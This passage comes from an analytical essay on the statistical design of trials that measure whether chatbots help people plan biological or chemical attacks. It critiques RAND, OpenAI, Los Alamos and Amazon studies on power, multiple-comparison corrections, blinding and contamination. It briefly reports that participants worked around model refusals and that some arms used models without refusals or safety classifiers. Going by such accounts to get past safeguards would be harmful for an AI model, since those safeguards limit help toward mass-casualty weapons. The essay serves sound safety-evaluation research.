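where N is the number of people, m is the size of each group, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. Take 60 students working at 20 laboratory benches, three to a bench, with a correlation of 0.5 between students at the same bench. They are worth 60/2, or 30, independent students. If the correlation is 1, as when a team hands in one plan, they are worth 20.

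Teams can still be the right choice. A real plot may involve several people, and team members can divide the work or correct each other's errors. People who share a room may also share a chatbot's answers, so assigning individuals to different arms would spoil the comparison. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends matching the unit of randomization to the way participants can influence one another. RAND correctly assigned whole teams. However, a trial with teams of three needs three times as many people for the same number of results.

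Meta tested Llama 3, a family of models it released in 2024, with small teams and short sessions, which make it much cheaper to collect more results. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which teams of two spent six hours writing a plan for a fictional biological or chemical attack. The researchers first ran a preliminary study with a power analysis to check that the sample would be large enough, and the main experiment found no significant uplift. However, six hours poorly represents a plot that might take months, and a power analysis helps readers only if they know which effect size the researchers were trying to detect.

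### Differences between teams

Large differences between teams were the main obstacle to precision in RAND's experiment. The standard deviation of the scores within an arm was about 0.9 points, four times the estimated difference between the arms. Even teams with the same task and the same chatbot differed widely. Counting the extra teams, three teams used model B in the third scenario, and they scored 1.25, 3.24 and 5.24.

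Mouton and colleagues conclude that who was on a team appeared to matter more than whether it had a chatbot. Three teams are weak evidence for this, especially because the black cell's score never went through the full process, but the spread among the 12 main teams also suggests it. The researchers list several causes of the differences between teams. Some teams thought the scenario's aims were unattainable and settled for lesser ones. Members differed in how well they knew the relevant research, how much time they could commit and what other deadlines they had.

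The variation does not bias the result, because teams were assigned chatbots at random. But the control arm had only four teams, so one strong biologist could noticeably shift its average.

One remedy is to make the teams more alike. The RAND researchers suggest standardising their skills and giving every team the same background information at the start. Practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues also proposed stratified randomization, in which researchers group people by experience and then randomly assign them within each group. Such steps would make a trial more sensitive and require few extra resources. However, if the participants are very similar, the results may not apply to attackers with other skills.

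The scenarios also differed in difficulty, but comparing teams only within the same scenario does not make the estimate from RAND's data more precise. The interval becomes about −1.3 to +0.9, slightly wider than before. Estimating the scenario effects uses some of the information in the data, and the scenarios explain too little of the variation to make up for that.

A more powerful design has the same people work both with and without the model. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) used this design for some participants in a trial of an unreleased Amazon model, described in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. The trial covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks. One group wrote a plan without the model on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. Comparing each person's two plans removes the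 effect of differences between people, which were the biggest problem in the RAND experiment.

The design is flawed because nobody revised a plan without the model. Any improvement on the second day could therefore come from the model's help, the extra time, or both. A group that spent both days with only the internet would have separated these effects. The trial's other main comparison, between people who had the model from the start and people writing their first plan without it, avoids this problem.

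### When every plan is poor

All 12 plans in RAND's experiment scored between untenable and problematic. The best reached 5.11 out of 9, and the researchers judged that none was detailed and accurate enough for an effective attack. The low scores are reassuring about the teams, but they make the experiment less informative about the chatbots because of what statisticians call a floor effect. If a plan has five fatal flaws and a chatbot helps a team fix two of them, the plan is still unworkable, and experts may give it nearly the same score.

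Mouton and colleagues offer three possible reasons, apart from the chatbots themselves, for the lack of a difference. The participants may have lacked the expertise to imitate real attackers, the study's design may have prevented anyone from producing a realistic plan, or biological attacks may be very hard to plan. They admit that either of the first two could produce a null result even if the chatbots were dangerous. To support the third, they cite a terrorism database covering about 50 years, in which only 36 of 209,706 attacks used a biological weapon.

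A single score can also hide an improvement in one part of a plan. Model A's teams scored 0.88 points higher than the internet-only teams for operations (p = 0.14) and 0.50 points lower for biology, and these differences largely cancel out in the viability score. The operational gain may well be luck, especially since it is the most favourable of several comparisons. But its confidence interval runs from about half a point worse to more than two points better, so the data don't rule out a substantial benefit. Such a benefit would matter to a group that already had a competent biologist.

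The researchers want future judges to score more specific parts of a plan, since two teams can both score 4 on biology for different reasons. Walsh likewise recommends comparing why plans failed. If teams with a chatbot got past an obstacle that stopped the others, their plans would be more worrying than the overall scores suggest.

Adding participants does not remove a floor effect. RAND's later trial, on cyberattacks, had 157 participants, over four times as many as the main comparison in the 2024 experiment. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains of tasks, with or without AI. If the success rate is close to zero in both arms, even thousands of participants may reveal little about how much closer the model brought them to success. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technically trained participants, though the trial's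 estimates were generally not statistically significant.

### The Los Alamos case against power

In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory argue that pursuing statistical power "does not make sense for uplift studies". They recommend that such studies instead describe in detail how people work with AI.

They reached this view after running a pilot. They recruited ten employees with no experience of laboratory biology and randomly assigned five to use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five the internet alone. All ten attempted the same routine, harmless molecular-biology procedure, which took three days. The participants worked separately, under observation, and could make two attempts. If they got stuck, an expert gave them limited help.

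On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT completed all three days, compared with one of the five without it. After the second attempt, the totals were four with ChatGPT and three without. A laboratory test then confirmed that three people with ChatGPT and two without it had made the intended product. The apparent benefit is 40 or 20 percentage points, depending on the outcome, and none of these differences is close to statistical significance. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, gives a p-value of 0.52 for the first attempt.

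With five people in each arm, hardly any result could have been statistically significant. Four people succeeding with ChatGPT and none without it would have just met the 0.05 threshold, as would five with it and one without. The researchers acknowledge that the study was too small for a statistical conclusion and describe its results as consistent with uplift, but the results are also consistent with ChatGPT making no difference or somewhat reducing success.

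The Los Alamos researchers prefer description for several reasons. People differ greatly in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and success is hard to measure. A trial takes weeks or months, so developers can't run one for each new model or change of interface. And counting successes doesn't show how AI helped or got in the way. While designing the pilot, the researchers tried a version of ChatGPT that accepted video and speech. It repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no such button. This discovery was useful because it suggested that a model could hinder malicious novices by refusing to explain how to operate common laboratory equipment.

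They also recommend dividing the procedure into segments and letting participants attempt each one even if they failed the one before. In the pilot, nine of the ten people got through the first day at the first attempt, and most of the failures came on the second day. Recording each stage shows where people need help, and it can also increase power, because a score for several stages contains more information than a single pass or fail. Paskov and colleagues report similar advice from other practitioners.

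The argument from variability is weak. Patients differ greatly too, and medical researchers respond by recruiting more of them and assigning them at random. When people vary a lot, a few striking observations are less trustworthy. Someone who watched only the first attempts at Los Alamos might conclude that ChatGPT tripled the success rate, but the laboratory's confirmation showed a difference of one person.

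The researchers still suggest that the number of people in the model arm should be about the inverse of the probability that an attacker would give up after a failure. If a determined attacker has only a 1% chance of giving up, they propose at least 100 participants, to detect uplift that occurs about 1% of the time. This is in effect a power calculation, and a rather optimistic one. If 1% of people succeed because of a model, a model arm of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one such success. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 300 people. Even then, the researchers would need a large control arm to show that the participant who succeeded could not have done so without the model.

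### What a release decision requires

Paskov and colleagues report that uplift studies increasingly inform decisions about deployment and regulation, and Amazon has since described using one in this way. This counts against the strongest claim in the Los Alamos paper, which is that the studies do not currently serve as a "go/no-go" test and so don't need to give a single clear answer. If that were true, a detailed account of people's behaviour might be enough.

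Gupta and colleagues recruited 527 non-experts for the trial of Amazon's model and set their thresholds in advance. A difference counted as material uplift only if it was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, amounted to at least 10% of the scale, and appeared both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised one. By this standard, the model gave material uplift for radiological attacks but not for the other three categories. Before wider release, the developers trained the model on examples aimed at the problem and updated their content filter. When they retested it, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

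In each category of the Amazon trial, 35 to 49 people had the model from the start, and 85 to 92 wrote their first plan without it. Groups of this size give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations, though correcting for multiple tests makes detection harder. The corresponding figure for the RAND experiment was 1.6 standard deviations, so the Amazon trial was far more sensitive. Its rule is still better at preventing false alarms than missed dangers. For example, a model that greatly helped people write plans but did little for revisions would not meet the standard.

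A smaller trial can still be useful if readers know its limits. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, provisionally advises researchers who run uplift trials to make clear what a trial does and does not have the power to show, especially if it is small. The Los Alamos researchers come close to following this advice, since they call their study a pilot and draw no conclusion about whether the model is safe.

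Well-powered trials are expensive, which is a good reason not to demand one for every release. The Los Alamos researchers sensibly propose that organisations share the cost of a few large trials, use them to find where AI helps people most, and build cheaper tests around those points. The large trials would need enough participants to distinguish real help from luck. Otherwise, the cheaper tests could measure the wrong things.

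## Analysing many outcomes: the OpenAI experiment

RAND's researchers gave each attack plan one main score, but they had too few plans. OpenAI recruited more people and took 25 measurements from each, five measures on each of five tasks. Whether its experiment found an effect depends on how the measurements are analysed. OpenAI's own tests found nothing statistically significant, but the company acknowledges that a single test of total accuracy would have produced a significant result.

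### A hundred people and five tasks

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with one cohort of 50 biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and another of 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Within each cohort, OpenAI randomly assigned 25 people to use only the internet and 25 to use the internet and GPT-4, its leading model at the time. The biologists given GPT-4 had a version that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students had the standard version. The trial had both a control group and randomization, although Gupta and colleagues later grouped it with evaluations that had neither.

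Gryphon Scientific, the contractor that also took part in RAND's experiment, wrote one task for each of five stages in creating a biological threat: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Participants answered in writing and did no laboratory work. Each task concerned a different process and a different biological agent, so nobody could combine the answers into a usable plan. Participants took the tasks in random order, so practice did not favour any one task. They worked alone in live, proctored sessions of up to five hours. The median finishing time was just over three hours in both cohorts, and only two of the 100 participants ran out of time.

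The five measures were:

- accuracy, meaning whether the answer included the key steps
- completeness, meaning whether it included the details needed to carry out those steps
- innovation
- the time taken
- how difficult the participant found the task

A virologist from Gryphon used a detailed rubric for each task to score the first three from 1 to 10, without knowing which arm an answer came from. A second outside expert confirmed the scores, and an automated grader checked them again.

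A participant who missed a basic step got no accuracy points for the more advanced steps that depended on it. Walsh points out that someone who made one early mistake and got everything else right could therefore score about the same as someone who found nothing. This scoring is realistic, because a failure at the start of a real process would prevent the rest. But it also means a participant can lose several points for one mistake, which makes scores more variable and a difference between the arms harder to detect.

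### What the scores showed

Experts with GPT-4 scored on average 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 points higher for completeness than experts without it. For students, the gains were 0.25 and 0.41 points. In magnification and formulation, students with GPT-4 reached the accuracy of experts who had only the internet. GPT-4 had no clear effect on the other measures. Innovation scores were low in both arms, each task took about 20 to 30 minutes with or without the model, and people in both arms found the tasks about equally difficult.

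The gain in completeness is weaker evidence than the gain in accuracy. OpenAI suggests it may reflect what people wrote down more than what they found. Chatbots produce long, detailed answers, whereas someone reading web pages may leave out details they have seen and understood.

OpenAI also counted how many people scored at least 8 for accuracy, the threshold it chose for increased concern. More people reached it with GPT-4 on almost every task, but none of these differences was statistically significant by Barnard's exact test, which compares success rates in small groups. A threshold of 7 gave similar results. Thresholds of 9 and 10 were uninformative because hardly anyone scored that high except in ideation. OpenAI then counted how many of the five tasks each person passed. Experts passed more with GPT-4, an effect OpenAI calls moderately large, but this difference was not significant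 either.

OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, and that this uplift is too small to be conclusive. It adds in a footnote that if it had assessed only total accuracy, and so not adjusted for multiple comparisons, "this difference would be statistically significant". It does not say which cohort it means, but it is more likely the experts, whose gain was more than three times as large.

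If the footnote refers to the experts, it gives a rough idea of how large a gain of 0.88 points is. With 25 people in each arm, a difference must be at least 1.68 times its standard error to pass a one-sided test at the 0.05 level. The standard error was therefore at most about 0.52 points, and the standard deviation of the experts' average scores was at most about 1.9, so the gain was at least 0.47 standard deviations. Psychologists would conventionally call this a medium effect, but that convention doesn't measure how dangerous the gain is.

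### How the Bonferroni correction works

Suppose GPT-4 had no effect on any outcome. A single test at the 0.05 level would still have a 5% chance of a false positive. With two independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95², or nearly 10%. With 25, it is 1 − 0.95²⁵, or 72%. A researcher who ran 25 tests and reported only the best result would therefore probably be reporting a false positive.

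The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 25 tests, the threshold becomes 0.05/25, or 0.002. If the model arm did better on one task with a p-value of 0.01, that result would be significant by itself but not after the correction. The correction limits the chance of any false positive among the 25 tests to at most 5%, however the outcomes are related.

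OpenAI compared average scores using one-sided t-tests, which look for a difference in only one direction. It tested five measures on five tasks in each of two cohorts, making 50 comparisons. The company does not say what number it divided the significance threshold by, so 25, the number of comparisons in one cohort, is only an illustration. None of the differences was significant after the correction. OpenAI repeated the analysis with the Mann-Whitney test, which uses the ranking of the scores instead of their averages, and got the same result.

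Without the correction, OpenAI's main finding could therefore have been that GPT-4 significantly improved accuracy. Walsh makes a slightly broader claim, that the results would have been significant without the correction. OpenAI concedes this only for total accuracy, so the results on individual tasks might not have been significant even without it.

The FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), which advises drug companies on this problem, describes several less strict methods. In the Holm procedure, researchers start with the smallest p-value and relax the threshold each time a result passes. This would not have changed OpenAI's result, because the smallest p-value must still pass the Bonferroni threshold, and OpenAI's did not.

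Resampling might have helped, but OpenAI does not report trying it. In this method, researchers keep each person's scores together, reshuffle the people between the arms thousands of times, and record the most extreme result from each shuffle. They then compare the real results with those extremes. People who do well on one task tend to do well on others, so 25 related outcomes offer fewer chances for a fluke than 25 unrelated ones. Resampling adjusts for this correlation, which the Bonferroni correction ignores.

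### What the correction costs

A stricter threshold makes real effects easier to miss. By the formula for the minimum detectable effect, a one-sided test with 25 people in each arm has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of (1.645 + 0.84) × √(2/25), or about 0.70 standard deviations. If researchers correct for 25 tests, the critical value rises from 1.645 to 2.88, and the detectable effect rises to about 1.05 standard deviations.

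| Number of tests | Threshold for each test | Effect detectable with 80% power (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.97 |
| 25 | 0.002 | 1.05 |
| 50 | 0.001 | 1.11 |

Correcting for five tests instead of one reduces statistical power about as much as correcting for 50 instead of five, so it hardly matters here whether OpenAI divided its significance threshold by 25 or by 50. If the true effect on an outcome were 0.70 standard deviations, correcting for 25 tests would cut the chance of detecting it from 80% to about 35%. OpenAI would have needed about 56 people in each arm, instead of 25, to bring that chance back to 80%.

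Recruiting more participants would have been expensive, since Walsh reports that OpenAI paid experts $100 an hour. OpenAI also kept the trial small partly because everyone who takes part learns something about making biological threats, and other developers who repeat the trial will expose still more people to that information. Running fewer statistical tests raises power without exposing anyone else.

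Much of OpenAI's correction also accounted for outcomes that matter less for safety, such as how difficult participants found a task, which no developer would treat as a reason to withhold a model. If the main analysis had covered only the experts' accuracy on the five tasks, the threshold would have been 0.01.

### Marcus's critique

Soon after the study appeared, Marcus argued that OpenAI had used the wrong analysis and understated the risk. He describes Bonferroni as a guard against fishing expeditions, in which a scientist with no clear hypothesis tries a great many correlations and reports the one that works. He thinks OpenAI needed only one test and no correction, because it had an obvious question from the start, whether a chatbot makes people more accurate. In his view, the correction made a significant result look weak. He assumes the mistake was accidental, but compares it to p-hacking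 in reverse, since p-hackers try analyses until a weak result looks significant.

This is a strong argument, because OpenAI's headline is about accuracy and total accuracy is the natural way to summarise five accuracy scores. The FDA also advises that a single primary endpoint needs no correction for multiple endpoints, but only if researchers specify it in advance. OpenAI names no primary endpoint and mentions no preregistration, so nobody outside the company can tell whether total accuracy was the main outcome before the results came in.

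The choice of primary endpoint matters because another reasonable endpoint gave a different answer. OpenAI could have chosen the number of tasks on which a person scored at least 8, which is arguably closer to real danger than an average. The difference on that measure was not significant, though OpenAI doesn't make clear whether it applied a correction there. *Multiplicity issues in clinical trials* (2024), which gives European regulatory advice, recommends a conservative approach such as Bonferroni for multiple tests that researchers did not foresee, and accepting the loss of power. OpenAI's correction was defensible by that standard, but it was a mistake to start the experiment without a primary endpoint.

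Even the uncorrected result might not satisfy a drug regulator. The FDA's *E9 Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998), the American edition of ICH E9, calls it preferable to halve the usual threshold to 0.025 for one-sided tests. OpenAI does not give its starting threshold, and its text does not include a p-value for total accuracy. If the threshold was 0.05 and the p-value was 0.04, the footnote would be correct but the result would not meet the 0.025 threshold.

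Marcus also argues that the direction of the results is significant. On each of the five tasks, more experts reached the score of 8 with GPT-4 than without it. Five tossed coins all come up tails one time in 32, or about 3%, so he considers the pattern significant "even by that crude measure".

That calculation treats the five tasks as separate experiments, but the same 50 experts did all of them. If random assignment happened to put the more capable experts in the model arm, that arm would tend to do better on every task. If people's scores on any two tasks had a correlation of 0.2, the model arm would come out ahead on all five about one time in 13, even if the model had no effect. With a correlation of 0.5, it would do so one time in six.

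A colleague whom Marcus quotes makes a similar argument from both cohorts, where nine of the ten comparisons favoured the model. If the model had no effect and the tasks were independent, the chance of nine or more comparisons favouring it would be about 1%. With a correlation of 0.5 within each cohort, it would be about 8%. The colleague predicts that a more elaborate analysis would find a "massively significant" effect, but the direction of ten differences can't establish that. Adding up each person's scores and then comparing people is better because it doesn't count one able person as five pieces of evidence. OpenAI's footnote reports the result of such a test, so it supports Marcus better than the coin-toss argument does.

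He then turns to formulation, where four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 scored at least 8, compared with one of the 25 without it. He writes that, on one reading, the model made experts four times as likely to succeed. The evidence for this is very thin, though he is right that a risk ratio of four deserves a follow-up. If the model made no difference and five of the 50 experts would have reached 8 anyway, at least four of those five would be in the model arm about 17% of the time (a one-sided Fisher's exact test). The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.5 to more than 30. Detecting a real difference between 4% and 16% with 80% power would take at least 75 people in each arm, three times as many as OpenAI had.

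Marcus also selected this comparison after seeing the results for all the tasks, which is the practice he says Bonferroni should guard against. "Succeeded" is too strong, because OpenAI regards only a score of 10 as successful completion of a step, and very few people scored even 9 in formulation.

He objects to the threshold analysis in general, because the bar of 8 is arbitrary and turning scores into passes and fails discards information. If scores roughly follow a bell curve and one person in ten passes, as in formulation, the passes and fails retain only about a third of the information in the scores. The 25 people in each arm then provide about as much information as nine would if their actual scores were used. Counting high scores suits Marcus's worry about a single malicious expert better than total accuracy does, but it needs a much larger trial.

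The experts seemed to benefit more than the students, but their model answered dangerous questions directly, while the students spent some of their time trying to get round refusals. The experts' larger gain could therefore come from their expertise, the model or both, so the experiment can't support Marcus's inference that experts are more of a concern than non-experts. OpenAI also declines to draw strong conclusions from comparing the cohorts, partly because its students were more educated and experienced than it had expected.

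Finally, he complains that OpenAI reported neither its p-value nor the test it had used. OpenAI did name its tests in the published study, listing the one-sided t-tests, the Mann-Whitney test and the Bonferroni correction in an appendix and Barnard's test in the main text. His complaint about p-values is partly fair. OpenAI tabulates them for its analysis of high scores, but gives none in the text for the differences in average accuracy that its headline result is based on.

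*RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) notes that published uplift studies often omit key details of their methods because of safety concerns. Those concerns are a good reason to withhold the tasks and rubrics, as OpenAI did, but not to withhold a p-value or the number of tests corrected for, which would not help an attacker.

### OpenAI's own doubts about significance

OpenAI interpreted the results as a sign that the version of GPT-4 without refusals may help experts find information about biological threats, and it warned against relying only on statistical significance. Most modern methods aim to prevent false positives, but OpenAI shares the view of Vaccaro and colleagues that a missed danger may do far more harm than a false alarm. OpenAI wanted the experiment to work as a "tripwire" that signals the need for caution and further testing, and the experiment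 would be of little use for this if it often missed real dangers.

This is partly consistent with medical practice. For side effects, the FDA advises in E9 that corrections for multiple tests are appropriate, "but the Type II error is usually of more concern". A Type II error is a failure to detect a real effect. E9 also recommends confidence intervals over significance tests for most comparisons of safety. The 95% confidence interval for the experts' gain in accuracy could extend up to about 1.9 points, more than twice the estimated gain.

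OpenAI's analysis fits poorly with its own argument, though. Bonferroni is among the most cautious ways to avoid false positives, but it allows more false negatives. A company that fears false negatives more could decide in advance to accept more false positives. If OpenAI had planned one test of the experts' accuracy and accepted a 20% chance of a false positive, the trial would have had 80% power to detect an effect of about 0.48 standard deviations with the same number of participants. A false positive at this stage would lead only to more testing, so accepting that higher risk seems reasonable.

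In medicine, researchers can also declare a trial exploratory, report every estimate with its interval and draw no firm conclusion. The FDA then asks for no correction, because nobody is relying on the tests to support a claim. OpenAI came close to this approach when it called its finding a starting point for research, but it still applied a correction meant for confirmatory trials and opened with a conclusion about the size of the uplift.

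OpenAI is also unsure what size of effect would matter. It knows of no established level at which better access to information becomes dangerous, and it expects that level to change as laboratory services become easier to obtain. It wants researchers to agree on such thresholds in advance. The Amazon trial set one at 10% of the scale. OpenAI's scale from 1 to 10 spans nine points, so the equivalent gain would be 0.9, and the experts gained 0.88. The two trials measured different things, so this comparison doesn't show that GPT-4 was safe or unsafe, but it does show that the trial's conclusion could depend heavily on a threshold that OpenAI had not set.

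### What one primary endpoint would have settled

Before recruiting anyone, OpenAI could have publicly named the experts' average accuracy over the five tasks as its primary endpoint and specified a single test at a stated significance level. E9 recommends that drug trials generally have only one primary variable. For AI trials, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends either one primary variable or a preregistered composite with justified weights. It also recommends that researchers state the smallest effect they could detect and the smallest that would matter in practice.

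Averaging the five scores also makes an effect easier to detect than testing each score separately, because good and bad luck on different tasks partly cancel out. Suppose GPT-4 raises accuracy by half a standard deviation on every task, and people's scores on different tasks have a correlation of 0.5. With 25 people in each arm and a threshold of 0.002, there is only about a one-in-three chance that any of the five tasks shows a significant effect. A single test of the average, with a threshold of 0.05, would have nearly a three-in-four chance of detecting the effect.

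Averaging can also hide effects on individual tasks. If the model helped a great deal with acquisition but hindered ideation, the two effects would offset each other, and the FDA warns that a combined endpoint loses power when its components move in different directions. Researchers should still publish the result for each task. These results need no correction for multiple comparisons if researchers use them only to describe where an established effect came from, not to claim new effects.

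OpenAI could also have tested the students without using a stricter significance threshold for the experts. In a fixed-sequence procedure, it would have tested the experts first at the 0.05 level, then tested the students at the same level only if the experts' result was significant. Merging the cohorts would have been simpler and lowered the detectable effect to about 0.50 standard deviations, but it would have combined results from two versions of the model in one estimate.

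A trial with many outcomes can still reach a clear verdict if researchers set the decision rule beforehand, as Gupta and colleagues did for the Amazon model. Their experts scored each stage of a plan on several measures, and a large enough improvement on any one could count as material uplift. Setting the rule first assures readers that the researchers didn't pick a convenient test afterwards.

If OpenAI had preregistered total accuracy as the endpoint, it would have had to report that GPT-4 without refusals significantly improved the experts' accuracy, by an estimated 0.88 points, assuming the footnote refers to the experts. If it had preregistered the number of high scores, it would probably have reported no significant difference, and Marcus would have had no grounds for preferring another test. The two sides could then have argued about whether a gain of that size brings anyone closer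 to making a weapon, which neither result would have shown.

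## Control groups, blinding and a changing model

The right statistical test does not help if the scores are biased. Randomization makes the arms similar at the start of a trial, but they can differ afterwards for reasons unrelated to how useful the model is. For example, participants without the model may become discouraged or secretly use a chatbot at home.

### Participants know which arm they are in

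In many drug trials, the control group takes a placebo, a pill that looks like the drug but has no active ingredient, so hope and disappointment affect both arms equally. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* points out that no placebo exists for a language model. A team could give the internet-only arm a chatbot that knows no biology, but people would probably notice. If they didn't notice and trusted its answers, they might do worse than with the internet alone, and the trial would exaggerate the real model's benefit.

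Trials of surgery and psychotherapy have much the same problem, and medical researchers often respond by blinding the people who assess the patients. But this does not correct for differences in how hard the participants tried.

People's beliefs can influence their results, which psychologists call an expectancy effect. In an uplift trial, this can raise or lower the estimated uplift. Participants with a chatbot may persist longer because help seems available, or they may stop checking their own work. Those without one may give up because they were not assigned the more interesting tool, or they may work unusually hard to beat the chatbot, which methodologists call the John Henry effect.

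A real attacker would also know that they had a chatbot, so any confidence it gives them is arguably part of its uplift. Paskov and colleagues write that researchers must choose whether to treat expectations as a distortion or as a feature of realistic AI use. Treating them as a feature makes sense only for the model arm. Disappointment or rivalry in the internet arm is purely a product of the experiment, because people who work without a model outside a trial have not lost out on one through random assignment.

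Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tracked participants' beliefs about whether chatbots helped during the eight-week laboratory trial with 153 novices. Between the second and eighth weeks, people in the internet arm became more convinced that a chatbot would have helped them, while people in the model arm became less convinced that chatbots were helping them. The internet arm therefore had growing reason to feel disadvantaged. But both arms reported similar effort and frustration on a standard workload questionnaire, and almost equal numbers left early or missed too many sessions (12 in the internet arm and 13 in the model arm). Serious demoralisation in the internet arm would probably have affected at least one of these measures.

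### Graders, judges and analysts

Researchers can blind the people who score the work and analyse the data, which matters most when scoring requires judgement. OpenAI blinded its human graders, but they may still have recognised answers from the model arm, because those tended to be longer and more detailed. The version the experts used also wrote longer lists than the standard one, quoted more figures and gave web addresses for its sources, some of them invented. Experts who pasted such passages into their answers would have given graders a strong clue that they had used the model.

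A grader who recognises a chatbot's style may mark the answer up, because they expect AI to help, or down, because they distrust it. Long answers can also seem more thorough, even to a grader who doesn't suspect AI use. OpenAI's detailed rubrics left less room for these biases than grading on overall impression would have, but could not remove them.

OpenAI does not report asking its graders to guess which arm each answer came from, which would have been an easy check. If blinding works perfectly, graders should be right about half the time. A higher rate could mean that blinding failed or only that the model arm's answers were better, so researchers should also ask graders to explain each guess. Removing the clues beforehand would be better still. Participants could fill in a form with a strict word limit, or an editor with no other role in the trial could rewrite every answer in the same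 plain style.

Mouton and colleagues describe the eight judges' jobs and degrees in their report on the RAND experiment, but do not say in its text or notes whether the judges knew which plans came from teams with a chatbot. Four judges worked for the same two organisations as the participants and might have recognised their colleagues' work. A judge who knew or guessed a plan's origin could have influenced the others in the group discussion. There is no evidence that this happened, but readers cannot rule it out, and a bias against plans made with AI would have helped to produce the null result.

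The laboratory trial had much stronger protections. An independent statistician assigned participants at times the researchers had registered in advance, using a program that took public random numbers from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, so nobody could repeat the draw until it gave a convenient result. Participants submitted samples under secret codes to two coordinators who had no part in assessment or analysis, and staff tested samples from both arms in mixed batches. The analysts wrote their code before they learned who was in which arm.

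Blinding the analysts proved useful. After the study ended, Hong and colleagues lowered the success threshold for one task to a fifth of its original level, because the supplies they had given participants made the original unrealistic. Changing the definition of success after collecting the data is normally a serious warning sign, but the researchers were still blinded, so they could not have picked a threshold to favour one arm.

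Blinded grading matters less when a computer can mark the answers, as with the multiple-choice questions in *LLM Novice Uplift*. The researchers who ran the sessions could still have given hints, so they worked without most of the answer keys and saw no results until data collection ended.

### Keeping the internet arm away from AI

Patients in the control group of a drug trial usually cannot get the drug, whereas anyone can open a chatbot. One practitioner therefore expects much more cheating in uplift trials, according to Paskov and colleagues. When people in the control group use the treatment, which researchers call contamination, uplift looks smaller than it is. Suppose that a quarter of the internet arm in the bicycle-wheel trial secretly used a chatbot and got the full benefit. That arm's expected success rate would rise from 40% to 45%, and the difference between the arms would shrink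 from 20 percentage points to 15. The researchers would need nearly 80% more participants to detect the smaller difference equally well.

Even honest participants can easily contaminate a trial by accident, because many search engines now show an AI-written summary above the results. OpenAI told its internet arm that using any generative AI, including AI features in search engines, would disqualify them. Staff took away the experts' phones, and a proctor watched their screens. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, participants avoided Google's summaries by searching under its "Web" tab. The researchers logged every use of a model on their own platform but concede that people could have used one elsewhere. They consider this unlikely because most of those doing the written tasks worked on site for an hourly wage, with no bonus for good answers. But people without a bonus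 also have less reason to try hard.

Ten participants in that study alternated between tasks with models and tasks without them. This controls for differences in ability, but anything a participant learned from a model could have helped on a later task without one, which would also make the uplift look smaller.

Hong and colleagues had participants work on laptops supplied by the study, and used filters on the devices and the network to block chatbots and AI search summaries for the internet arm. Participants could read online forums but not post questions, and the researchers blocked email and messaging so that nobody could ask an expert. The two arms worked in separate spaces. The researchers also banned study at home, but had no comparable way to enforce this over eight weeks.

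In the exit survey, four of the 76 people in the internet arm admitted using AI, in no more than a quarter of their sessions. Even if all four had received the full benefit, this would have hidden only about 5% of the true effect. Others may have used AI without admitting it, but a great many would have had to do so to hide a large effect. Mouton and colleagues kept RAND's teams on a protected network but do not describe any check on whether the internet-only teams used a chatbot.

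Dropping participants who break the rules can introduce a new bias. If struggling participants are the most likely to cheat, removing them raises the internet arm's average and makes the uplift look smaller. Hong and colleagues kept the four people who broke the rules in their main analysis, then repeated it without them, and no conclusion changed.

### Whether the comparison should be free of AI

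An internet arm without AI is also becoming less realistic. When OpenAI ran its experiment, about half of the students already used language models every day. Those in the internet arm had to give up a familiar tool, and they may have been worse at searching without it than people who had never relied on one. As AI spreads, the internet arms of such trials increasingly consist of people who normally use AI and have had to stop for the trial.

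The right control group depends on the question. To learn how much AI in general has changed what novices can do, researchers need a control group without AI. This design also comes closest to OpenAI's "High" threshold, which uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline. A developer deciding whether to release a new model may instead want to know what it adds to the models people can already use, in which case the control group should have those models.

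Relying only on the second comparison is risky. One practitioner in the interviews called this a "boiling frog" problem, because a series of small steps can conceal a large change. Suppose that each of five successive models raises novices' success rate by 20% relative to the one before. The risk ratio in each comparison would be only 1.2, which a small trial would probably fail to detect, yet the final success rate would be about 2.5 times the initial one. A trial with three arms (no AI, existing models and the new model) would allow both comparisons but would need more participants.

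### What the model arm receives

A drug trial specifies the dose. In an uplift trial, the equivalent details include the model version, whether it refuses dangerous questions and what training its users get.

Refusals affected the RAND experiment. Model A declined many detailed questions, and the team that used it in the third scenario found it hard to use even as a research assistant and turned to Google. Model B answered more readily, but one team needed four or five attempts to get some answers, and another thought the model might have slowed its work. The null result could therefore mean that the models had little useful knowledge, that their safeguards worked, or both.

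A keyword search flagged refusals in about 10% of conversations for students in OpenAI's study and about 1% for the experts, who had the version without refusals. A second check, using GPT-4 to classify the conversations, flagged 28 cases among students and 17 among experts. Both counts include technical errors, which may account for many of the experts' cases. Hong and colleagues gave their participants models without safety classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous content.

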